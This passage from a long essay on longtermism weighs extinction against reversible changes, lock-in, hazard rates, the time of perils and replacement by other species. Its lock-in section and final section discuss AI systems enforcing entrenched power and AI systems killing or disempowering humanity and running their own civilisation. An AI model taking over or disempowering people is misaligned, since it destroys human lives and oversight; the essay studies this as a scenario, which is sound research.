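### Reversible changes and inevitable ones

The model also explains why a permanent change may not make a persistent difference. In a reply to Hutchinson, Vasco Grilo supposes that the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens will last forever, and estimates that it speeds up the move to cage-free farming by 3 to 10 years. If his estimate is right, campaigners for the ban achieved a few years of progress, even though the hens will never go back into cages. Grilo wonders why attempts to help the far future should be any different. Preventing extinction is different because a world that had lost its humans would not get them back a few years later.

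The benefit of faster progress is also limited. Greaves and MacAskill imagine bringing forward the living standards of 2030 by one year, so that every later generation is a year ahead. Suppose that a year is worth 1 today, that the value rises to 3 over the next few thousand years, and that it then stays there until civilisation ends on a fixed date. We gain one more year at 3 and lose one year at 1, so the total gain is 2, whether the value stays at 3 for a thousand years or a million.

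Political reforms have both problems. Opponents can repeal a reform, and if it fails this time, supporters can try again. Tarsney therefore expects nullifying events may be much more frequent for changes in institutions and values than for extinction. If one happens every 200 years on average, a reform has about a one in 70 billion chance of still making a difference after 5,000 years. Perhaps some constitutions could last far longer, if they were strong enough to resist bad rulers and flexible enough to adapt. He suspects the obstacle is that we don't know which reforms would last or how to protect them.

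### A war that kills 99% of people

Parfit made the best-known comparison between extinction and a catastrophe that leaves survivors. He claimed that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between no disaster and the one that kills 99% (cited in Arepo 2025, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*).

Parfit claimed that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everybody is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. He was counting future people as well as those killed. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because a war that kills 99% of the 8 billion people alive causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds just 80 million. Suppose that the survivors restore the population at a steady rate over 1,000 years. The war then means losing about 4 trillion person-years,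 or 50 billion lives. If humanity would otherwise have lasted 100,000 years, killing everybody would mean losing 10 trillion lives. The difference between killing 99% and killing everybody is then about 200 times the difference between peace and killing 99%.

This depends on the survivors recovering. If the population stayed at 80 million for the whole 100,000 years, there would be 100 billion lives, only 1% of the original ten trillion. The war that killed 99% of people would then have eliminated 99% of the future, and Parfit's ranking would be reversed. Extinction would still be worse, but only by the remaining 1%.

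Arepo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a collapse is worrying even if the survivors rebuild. Before an advanced civilisation can spread to other stars, it has to get through a period in which it could destroy itself. Survivors of a collapse would have to rebuild with less coal and oil and poorer ores, so they would probably develop more slowly and spend longer in that period.

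If the risk of collapse is *c* per year and the dangerous period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through it without a collapse is (1 − *c*)^*N*. In one of Arepo's cases, the risk is 0.3% per year and the period lasts 155 years, 80 of which have passed since 1945.

- Our chance now: 0.997^75 ≈ 80%
- The survivors' chance, if their dangerous period is four times as long: 0.997^620 ≈ 16%

On these figures, a collapse removes four fifths of our chance of reaching the stars, so it is about 80% as bad as extinction. If the survivors' dangerous period is only 1.4 times as long, their chance of reaching the stars is 52%, and the collapse is about 35% as bad as extinction.

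These figures leave out the possibility that civilisation collapses and recovers repeatedly. If every collapse leaves survivors who rebuild, and each dangerous period is 1.4 times as long as the one before, the chance of eventually succeeding is about 97% today and 84% after one collapse. A collapse is then only about 13% as bad as extinction. If each period is instead four times as long as the one before, further attempts have almost no chance of success, and a collapse is still about 80% as bad as extinction. The result therefore depends heavily on how much longer each period gets, which Arepo admits is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that survivors could have an easier time than we did, because they could reuse materials from our ruins. Arepo replies that much of our refined metal could corrode away within about 500 years.

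Arepo's measure of success also demands much more than our example does. Humans lived for about 200,000 years without industry, so survivors might last another 100,000 even if they never rebuilt industry or reached the stars.

### Lock-in without extinction

Hutchinson wrote her May 2026 post because many longtermists had moved on from extinction to other dangers, especially that a few people might use AI to seize extreme power. This confused her, because extinction still seemed to her the clearest case of lock-in. Dictatorships, by contrast, have often ended when the dictator died. Technology might now keep dictators alive, but new technologies have upset the balance of power in the past, and advanced AI would bring a great many more.

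William MacAskill defends the opposite view in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He adopts a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability.

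In an interview quoted in *What is lock-in?*, Finnveden gave a simpler definition, in which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Extinction satisfies both definitions, but the longer one is broader. A contest between the United States and China for control of the world might satisfy only the longer one, because the result could determine which systems of government were ever possible even if the winner's own system changed repeatedly.

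MacAskill concedes that societies have been in constant flux so far. But a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, and he thinks that the main causes of social change could come to an end. He assumes that we have a reasonable chance of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in our lifetimes, and that it would then speed up technological progress enormously. Several things could make a set of values or a distribution of power last:

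- **Enforcement by AI.** Rulers could train an AGI to uphold a constitution and put it in charge of the army and police. They could store copies in many places and reload the original from time to time, to check that its successors had kept the same goals.
- **Rulers who never die.** MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
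- **Control over beliefs.** People might design their successors to share their values, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could ever change them.
- **Fewer shocks and rivals.** A society that had already discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions, and a world government would face no foreign competitors.
- **Unconquerable territory.** If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely.

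Space settlement is a less secure example of lock-in than it sounds. When a commenter suggested it as a likely one, Hutchinson replied that faster spacecraft might overtake the first ones, though she acknowledged that very rapid technological progress could change this.

These methods don't all have to be ready at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It takes 14 stages to get past 100,000 years, so if each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 23% chance of lasting that long. If every stage lasted only 10 years, the government would need 10,000 successes in a row and would have practically no chance. MacAskill's argument works only if having power makes it easier to keep, so that the annual risk of losing it keeps falling.

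Even then, the regime has to keep succeeding, whereas extinction lasts on its own. Despite this difference, a 23% chance of permanent tyranny would still be terrible. The more serious doubt is whether the chance is anywhere near that high. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his case that this century could shape the very long-run future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Riedel, whose informal notes he had relied on, later wrote a full report with Finnveden and Shulman. It explains how an AI could preserve a set of goals, but no society has ever tried this, so nobody has observed how often it fails.

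MacAskill nevertheless expects about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Both estimates are judgements, and they seem too confident to me as estimates of what we can *predictably* influence, because much could be settled this century without anyone being able to tell beforehand which choice would lead to a good outcome.

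*Beyond Existential Risk* mainly criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he defines as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule would be sensible if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, because then only the probability of getting an extremely good one would matter. But future resources may be divided among groups with very different values, and the future's total value could then fall anywhere in between.

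Its central example resembles the earlier case of mass surveillance. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but it would also make society more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5% at every later date. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it, yet Bostrom's rule still favours the government.

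The example depends on the authoritarianism lasting. Suppose that the future is 100,000 years long, that each year counts equally, and that people restore their freedoms after 1,000 years. The loss is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05% of the total, and the government is the better choice by 0.95% of the total. The two options are equal if the loss lasts for 20,000 years. Someone who thinks political changes fade within centuries should therefore accept the government, and someone who expects them to be permanent should refuse it, even if they agree about how bad extinction and authoritarianism are.

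Extinction may also be less unusual in having lasting effects than Hutchinson first supposed. Ben Millwood, replying to her, points out that people often expect space settlement to protect humanity by preventing any single disaster from reaching everyone. If it does, it might protect ideas and social structures in the same way. Hutchinson herself suspects that she treated a small chance of locking in values or governments as zero, and treated preventing extinction as sure to last, even though humanity could still die out a few decades later.

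## How much time is gained by avoiding an early extinction

If humanity gets past year 30, it can still go extinct in year 31 or any later year. In his reply to Hutchinson, Millwood argued that saving humanity therefore only delays its end, unless the risk of extinction later becomes permanently very low. The example specifies the length of the delay, but a real decision requires estimating it.

### What a percentage point is worth

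The hazard rate is the probability of extinction per unit of time, given survival until then. Suppose it is a constant *h* per century, and let *L* be the average number of further centuries that humanity survives. To get any of them, humanity has to survive the present century, which has a probability of 1 − *h*. If it does, it has gained one century and faces the same prospects as before, which are worth another *L*. So

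*L* = (1 − *h*) × (1 + *L*), which gives *L* = (1 − *h*) / *h*.

If the risk of extinction per century is a small constant *h*, humanity survives for about 1/*h* centuries on average. A risk of 2% gives an average of about 50 centuries, or 5,000 years, and a risk of 0.1% gives about 100,000 years, as in the example. Actual survival times could vary widely around the average. At 0.1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting more than 100,000 years and a 5% chance of dying out within 5,000.

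Suppose we cut this century's risk by one percentage point and leave all later risks unchanged. In one case out of 100, humanity survives when it would otherwise have died out. It then gets this century plus *L* more, for a total of exactly 1/*h* centuries. The average gain is therefore 0.01/*h* centuries.

| Risk after this century | Average future if we survive this century | Chance of lasting 100,000 years | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one point | The same gain in lives |
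|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% per century | 500 years | practically none | 5 years | 500 million |
| 2% per century | 5,000 years | 1 in 600 million | 50 years | 5 billion |
| 0.1% per century | 100,000 years | 37% | 1,000 years | 100 billion |
| 1% per million years | 100 million years | 99.9% | 1 million years | 100 trillion |

The numbers of lives are based on a population of 8 billion and 80 years per life. A risk of 0.1% can't be reduced by a percentage point, so the last two rows apply only if this century is more dangerous than later ones.

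The hazard rate affects how much we gain by delaying extinction, but even a short delay is worth having if the extra years are good. In the example, ten trillion lives were at stake, so lowering the risk of early extinction by one in a million was worth ten million lives. At a constant hazard rate of 2% per century, the same reduction is worth 500,000. We can make this argument without predicting future wars or religions, but we still need to estimate the hazard rate over the next several thousand years.

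### Why pessimism can weaken the case

Many people who want to prevent human extinction also think the risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by that date. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that such estimates usually make prevention less valuable, though one would expect the opposite.

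His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, and counts nothing after extinction. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Suppose an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. It raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r*, so the act is worth

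*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk of extinction is worth half a century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. With 8 billion people alive, removing a trillionth of the risk is worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

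As the table shows, lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 50 years when the risk is 2% but only 5 years when it is 20%. Counting in percentage points is therefore worse for the pessimist than counting in halvings, even though it might seem unfair to treat halving a large risk as no harder than halving a small one.

Growth doesn't solve the problem either. If the value of each century rises with the cube of time, as it might while humanity spreads through space, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and 75 million when it is 0.2%. Growth raises both figures, but it puts most of the value in distant centuries that a pessimist doesn't expect us to reach. If every century instead had the same value, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in all future centuries would be worth only five ninths of a century.

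*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which the prospect of extinction makes people impatient, because it is better to consume before the disaster than to save for a time that may never come. Acknowledging the risk therefore weakens their incentive to prevent it.

Thorstad doesn't think existential risk is very high, as he told Pierson and Gibert in the podcast interview *David Thorstad* (2025). He assumes for the sake of argument that his opponents are right about the danger and works out what follows. His arithmetic is correct if the hazard rate is constant.

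### The time of perils

Pessimists can escape by denying that the rate is constant. The time of perils hypothesis, which people usually credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that risk is high now because our technology has outrun our ability to handle it, and that it will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, counting this one, and that the risk afterwards is *s* per century. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

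*fv* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. The part after it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. Humanity reaches safety because of the act only if the act prevents extinction this century, which has probability *fr*, and humanity then survives the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries unaided.

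If the risk is 20% per century for now, and we cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, the formula gives these gains in years of present-day value:

| Risk after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 200 years | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per century | 160 | 36 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.1% per century | 1,600 | 280 | 39 | 10 |
| 0.01% per century | 16,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 10 |

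Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces that risk on each day of this year. Either would have a long and happy life after surviving the dangerous period. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die before the year ends and would do better to enjoy the time left.

How long the danger lasts also determines whether a higher estimate of the risk strengthens or weakens the case for reducing it. If the danger ends with this century, *N* is 1, and cutting the risk by a tenth is worth twice as much at a risk of 40% as at 20%. Thorstad's paradox then disappears, and the ordinary view that we should do more about bigger dangers is right.

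Space settlement is one possible reason to expect the danger to end soon. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle space, so that no single disaster could reach everybody. Suppose that three settlements each have a 10% chance of destruction per century. If disasters strike them independently, the chance of losing all three in the same century is 0.1%. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that reaches every settlement, such as an engineered disease that travels by ship, the total risk stays above 1% however many settlements we build.

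Thorstad thinks the main dangers are ones that can spread between distant settlements. Distance protects best against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, but Ord estimates all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 for the next century, out of his total of one in six. Settlers around other stars might get years of warning, but people won't have spread that far for many millennia, and on the pessimist's figures humanity would very probably be extinct by then.

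Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason why the risk of extinction might fall. In his model, consumption raises the risk and a safety sector lowers it. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. So it makes sense for them to move workers and research into safety, and under certain conditions the risk falls towards zero. Some economists expect pollution to rise and then fall for the same reason.

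Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several doubts about it. The dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, although each country would prefer to let others pay for everyone's safety.

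Growth could even raise the risk. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), advanced AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, and eventual extinction is certain.

Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser, which Thorstad finds too vague to support a forecast. He takes greater international unity as an example. A world government would care about everyone's survival. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would care about less than seven times as many people as either of their governments does. The risk, however, has to fall by a factor of 200 to get from 20% per century to 0.1%.

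### One-off dangers

Matthew Rendall's reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), argues against assuming a constant extinction rate. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible and the second far too low.

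Some dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, can threaten us century after century, but we may face others only once. For example, if superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, or if we build it and survive, we may not face that risk again. Rendall adds that a benign superintelligence might remove the other dangers too. He puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and admits that this is just his judgement.

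Thorstad's paper sets AI aside in a footnote because the subject is too large to settle there. This leaves a big gap, since AI is one of the few things that could plausibly lower the hazard rate by a factor of thousands within a century or two, though it could also raise it.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, as in the 100,000-year example, the chance of lasting that long would have been 5%, so the risk was probably lower than that for most of the time. (This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone able to check will find that their ancestors survived.) For an average future of 100,000 years, the risk would therefore have to return to about its old level, or could even stay a little above it. An average future of 100 million years would require a risk about a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate for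 natural disasters alone.

A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's earlier presentation of the argument, makes a similar comparison with individual lives. Someone who survives a shooting usually returns to about their earlier risk of death. It is much harder to think of anyone whose risk rises sharply and then settles far below its original level. Still, nobody can uninvent engineered diseases, so even a return to the old level of risk would require almost perfect control of such dangers, century after century.

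### How likely the long future has to be

The published paper calls the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive, whereas Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the hypothesis "probably false". In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, Chappell replies that this hardly matters, because a hypothesis can be improbable and still contribute most of the expected value.

Suppose we are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 2% per century, and give a 1% probability to its falling to 1% per million years after this century. Cutting this century's risk by one point then has an expected gain of

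0.99 × 50 years + 0.01 × 1,000,000 years ≈ 10,050 years.

More than 99% of the time gained comes from the possibility we think is 1% likely. It would contribute more than the constant rate at any probability above about one in 20,000.

In a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad answers that longtermists have to argue for the 1%. The versions of the hypothesis that yield enormous values combine four claims: that the risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Most claims that specific about the distant future deserve a tiny probability. As a comparison, Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he sees no reason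 to give that a 1% probability either. He also warns that relying on a 1% probability three times, in answer to three independent objections, leaves a combined probability of one in a million.

Chappell responded in the comments that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils, and that he used the 1% only to show how expected value works. He seems right about the carols. Almost everybody wants humanity to survive, so we should expect people to keep working on it, and nobody is working on the carols. But a general wish to survive doesn't make a risk of 1% per million years likely, and the calculation depends on that figure. With a later risk of 0.1% per century, the long future would need a probability of 5% to contribute as much as the constant rate does. That is a much higher probability, though it is required of a much more modest hypothesis.

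The risk could also fall gradually. A commenter on Chappell's post objected that a long future requires absurdly low risks in later centuries, but then withdrew the objection. If the risk in the *N*th century from now shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, it never looks implausibly low for a species that has survived that long, yet the average length of the future is infinite.

This is true, but the average grows towards infinity very slowly as we count more of the future. Suppose that the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after that, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 4/(*N* + 4), or 0.4% for 100,000 years. If we count only the next billion years, the average future is about 5,800 years. Suppose instead that the risk starts at one in five and halves every century. Humanity then has a 65% chance of surviving for as long as the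 physical universe allows. Both risks fall towards zero, so knowing that humanity will become safer isn't enough without knowing roughly how fast.

### A billion years and 100,000 years

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who devised the Dolphin Argument, thinks our decisions should give no weight to what happens more than a billion years from now. One of his reasons is that we have negligible influence on events that remote, even assuming we know which acts make humanity more likely to survive.

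He imagines a donation that leads to a trillion extra happy lives after that date. A chain of events has to connect the donation to those lives, and the donation must cause every link and the lives must depend on every link. The chain breaks if something later cancels the donation's effect, such as humanity dying out anyway. It also breaks if the same lives would have existed without the donation. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is 0.5^10,000,000, or one in a number with about three million digits.

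Schwitzgebel also considers a much more generous case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years will nearly eliminate existential risk and lock in good values, and that if it does, the chance of extinction or some other break is only 1% per million years. The chance of then lasting a billion years without a break is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Multiplying this by the initial 1% gives roughly one chance in 2.3 million, before accounting for the chance of surviving the first 10,000 years or for how little a single donation is likely to achieve.

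Over 100,000 years, a 50% chance of breaking each century still leaves the chain only about a one in 10^301 chance of surviving (0.5^1000). But 50% is much too high for extinction. Preventing extinction can't become redundant in the way that most good deeds can, so unless another civilisation would have arisen in humanity's place, the chain breaks only if humanity dies out later. Schwitzgebel's 50% would then have to be the risk of extinction per century, and at that risk humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving the 3,000 centuries it already has.

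In the generous case, where the risk of a break is 1% per million years, the chance of one within 100,000 years is only 0.1%. The calculation also concerns the world after a billion years, whereas the case against early extinction depends on the total of all the years before then. At the same 1% risk per million years, only 0.004% of futures reach the billionth year, but the average future still lasts about 100 million years.

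The period before humanity reaches safety is a bigger problem for the argument. Schwitzgebel allows 10,000 years for it. At an extinction risk of 2% per century, humanity has a 13% chance of surviving that long, and at the pessimist's 20% the chance is about one in five billion.

A much less generous rate also gives his 0.004%. The example's 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, so if the risk is 1% per *century*, the chance of lasting that long is again 0.99^1000. Extinction in year 100,030 would then be a wildly optimistic alternative to extinction in year 30. The realistic alternative would be about 10,000 more years, which is a tenth of the time in the example but still some 300 times the 30 years before the early extinction.

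## Whether something else would take humanity's place

If humanity dies out in year 30, there will almost certainly be no humans in year 100,000, but there could still be a replacement civilisation. It wouldn't bring back anybody who died, but it might supply much of the value that humanity would have added.

### Two chances of one half

In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) gives a rough estimate that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species building a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, or if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there would be around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

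Suppose each chance is 50% and they are independent. The probability that nobody replaces us is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point therefore raises the chance that anybody lives in this part of the universe by only a quarter of a point. If we also assume that a replacement would be as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it would be if nothing could replace us. MacAskill gives the same figure as an example.

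The two chances are probably not independent, however. Both a new intelligent species and aliens are likely if intelligence evolves easily, and unlikely if it evolves only by a fluke. Suppose we think it equally likely that both chances are 90% and that both are 10%. Each still averages 50%, but the probability that nobody replaces us rises from 25% to 41%.

The cause of extinction matters too. A virus that infects only humans would leave the apes alive, but a large asteroid might not. MacAskill warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability.

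The figure for aliens is even less certain. Maxime Riche, who has written a series of posts on this question, estimates that other civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources in space that humanity would otherwise have used. His estimate gives extra weight to crowded universes because they may contain exact copies of us who make the same choices, so that each choice has more effect. If we count only what our own acts cause, the figure falls to at most 50%, and to at most 1% on one model.

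### Better or worse than us

To judge extinction bad, we need only believe that human civilisation is better than nothing, unless another civilisation might replace it. In that case, we also have to compare ours with civilisations that nobody has observed. If human civilisation is worth 1 and a replacement worth *k* has a 75% chance of appearing, the expected loss from extinction is 1 − 0.75*k*. The loss is 0.63 if the replacement is half as good as human civilisation and 0.25 if it is equally good. If the replacement is more than a third better, extinction is a gain.

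*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that animal, alien or AI successors might do worse than humans in expectation. Dave Cortright, commenting on Hutchinson's post, thought it speciesist to assume that nothing could be better than humans. Millwood replied that humanity is like somebody who wakes up in the cab of a runaway truck and grabs the wheel because nobody else has. This analogy gives humans a good reason to take charge, but it doesn't show that they would do better than whoever replaced them.

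A critic of Riche pointed out a problem with assuming that aliens would be exactly as good as us. If we could make our own civilisation better or worse by trying, it seems arbitrary which of these levels of goodness we assign to the aliens. Riche answered that this hardly matters while the differences are below 1%, but that it could matter for whoever chooses the values of the first superintelligent AI. An error of 1% would be small compared with the 25% at stake.

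Schwitzgebel suggests that a successor could be better than us by being gentler. He imagines descendants of dolphins or bonobos who care more about play, art and love than we do, and less about technology and conquest. Their lives might be as good as ours, and without our weapons they might have a better chance of lasting a billion years. He wants to show that this story is as plausible as the longtermist one, so that we trust neither. He isn't recommending extinction.

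Without advanced technology, the gentle species couldn't deflect an asteroid or settle another planet. At Ord's estimate of natural risks, one in 10,000 per century, it would last about a million years on average and have practically no chance of lasting a billion.

In *Futures Sustainability*, Tonn (2007) says that Earth's life would do better without humans only if the chance that intelligence evolves again, multiplied by the chance that the new species avoids extinction, is greater than the chance that humans avoid it. Tonn thinks humans give Earth's life its best chance.

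His condition is too favourable to extinction, because a successor species could still evolve if humanity survived now and died out later. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of lasting, that a new species has a 50% chance of evolving, and that it would then have a 40% chance of lasting.

- Humans die out now: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance that somebody lasts
- Humans continue, and leave the planet intact if they fail: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%
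- Humans continue, and ruin the planet if they fail: 10%

Tonn's condition favours extinction here, since the successor's 20% chance is higher than our 10%. But dying out now is better only if our later failure would cut the successor's chance to below about 11%. Schwitzgebel's story therefore depends more on how much damage we would do before dying out later than on how gentle dolphins are.

### How likely intelligence is to evolve again

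The pessimistic case starts from a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so it is odd that they take similar lengths of time. Carter's explanation was that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star allows, so on nearly every planet it never appears. On the few planets where it does, it usually appears late, and only there can anybody notice the coincidence.

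In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) statistically modeled four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. They assumed almost nothing in advance about how long each one takes, and corrected for the fact that observers exist only where all four happened in time. They found that the average waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

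This doesn't make a second intelligent species as improbable as the first. If humans vanished, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals with large brains would still exist. Only the last transition would have to happen again. Suppose for simplicity that it happens at a constant rate.

| Average wait for a new intelligent species | Chance within 100,000 years | Chance within 500 million years | Chance within 1 billion years |
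|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0.1% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 500 million years | 0.02% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 billion years | 0.005% | 22% | 39% |
| 10 billion years | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

MacAskill puts the chance above 50%. That requires an average wait of less than about 1.4 billion years if Earth has a billion years left, or less than about 720 million if it has only 500 million.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion would fail if another model explained the long delays without rare luck. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose such a model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, arguing that each transition may have had to wait until the environment allowed it. People can't live permanently in air with less than a little over half of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only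 about 400 million years, so humans could not have existed during the first 91% of Earth's history, however lucky evolution had been.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that improbability explains why human-like intelligence is unique. Crows use tools, many animals solve problems, and octopuses do both, even though their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before our species took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. If so, our disappearance would reopen the niche, though the relatives best placed to fill it, such as the Neanderthals, are already extinct.

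The authors don't claim to have refuted Carter, and some evidence supports his view. The biologist Ernst Mayr observed that of perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one developed human-like intelligence. Chimpanzees have not built a civilisation in the roughly six or seven million years since their lineage separated from ours. Some linguists think that language arose suddenly, as a by-product of other changes. If language needed a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, it could take an extremely long time to appear again.

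Earth's remaining time is also uncertain. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for the biosphere, or at least for ecosystems of land plants. In Carter's model, the time left after intelligence appears is roughly the planet's total habitable lifetime divided by the number of improbable steps plus one. That suggests about four such steps if one billion years remain, and about two if 1.9 billion remain. So a longer future would give evolution more time to produce a successor, and would be some evidence that fewer of the steps were improbable. But *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) cautions that even a single step could be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

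Ord is less hopeful than MacAskill. He told Big Think that re-evolution is a safety net, but one with "a much smaller chance than people imagine". He expects Earth to support complex life for only about another 500 million years. The evidence doesn't determine the average wait for re-evolution to within a factor of ten, so neither is clearly wrong.

### What a successor changes over 100,000 years

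Evolution can repeat itself quickly, as it did with a bird called the Aldabra rail, but replacing humanity would be harder. Big Think describes how the rail's ancestors flew from Madagascar to a remote atoll and lost the ability to fly. A flood wiped them out, and after the sea fell, more rails flew over from Madagascar and became flightless too, all within about 136,000 years. This second population came from a parent species that still existed elsewhere, and it only had to lose an ability. After human extinction, no parent population would remain, and the new species would have to gain a very complicated ability.

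A successor would therefore probably arrive long after the 100,000 years between early and late extinction. Suppose that one has a 50% chance of appearing within a billion years, at a constant rate, and then lasts as long as humanity would have.

| Human future lost | Average share of that time with a successor present |
|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 0.003%, or about 3 years |
| 100 million years | 3% |
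| 1 billion years | 28% |
| 1 trillion years, among other stars | almost 50% |

Of the ten trillion lives at stake in the example, the successor would replace only a few hundred million. MacAskill's much larger discount applies to futures so long that a delay of several hundred million years hardly matters. A longtermist who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of trillions of years of space settlement should therefore take replacement seriously. Someone concerned with the next 100,000 years can nearly ignore it, at least if the successor has to evolve.

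If humanity lasts another 100,000 years, a later species starts about 100,000 years later. This delay shortens the successor's time only if it would still have been alive when Earth became uninhabitable. If it had a 50% chance of surviving that long, it would lose 50,000 years on average, half of what humanity gained. If it typically lasted a million years, it would lose only about 35 years on average.

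### Replacement by AI

AI systems that killed everybody in year 30 could be running their own civilisation in year 31, rather than hundreds of millions of years later. MacAskill thinks that AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. In that case, we could infer little about the total value of the next 100,000 years from the fact that no humans were alive. The deaths of eight billion people would be terrible in themselves, but the rest of the comparison would depend on what the AI systems did and whether they had experiences that could be good or bad for them.

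A takeover might also leave people alive but powerless, which the formula for comparing acts would count as survival.

MacAskill uses AI takeover to challenge people who think that extinction is the only lasting outcome we can predictably influence. A takeover wouldn't leave the future empty, so to object to it they have to judge that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. If they can make that judgement, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. One reply is that human-led futures resemble each other more than they resemble a future run by machines. MacAskill answers that human-led futures probably vary dramatically in value too. That would make the choice between them important, but it wouldn't show that anyone can tell in advance which is better.

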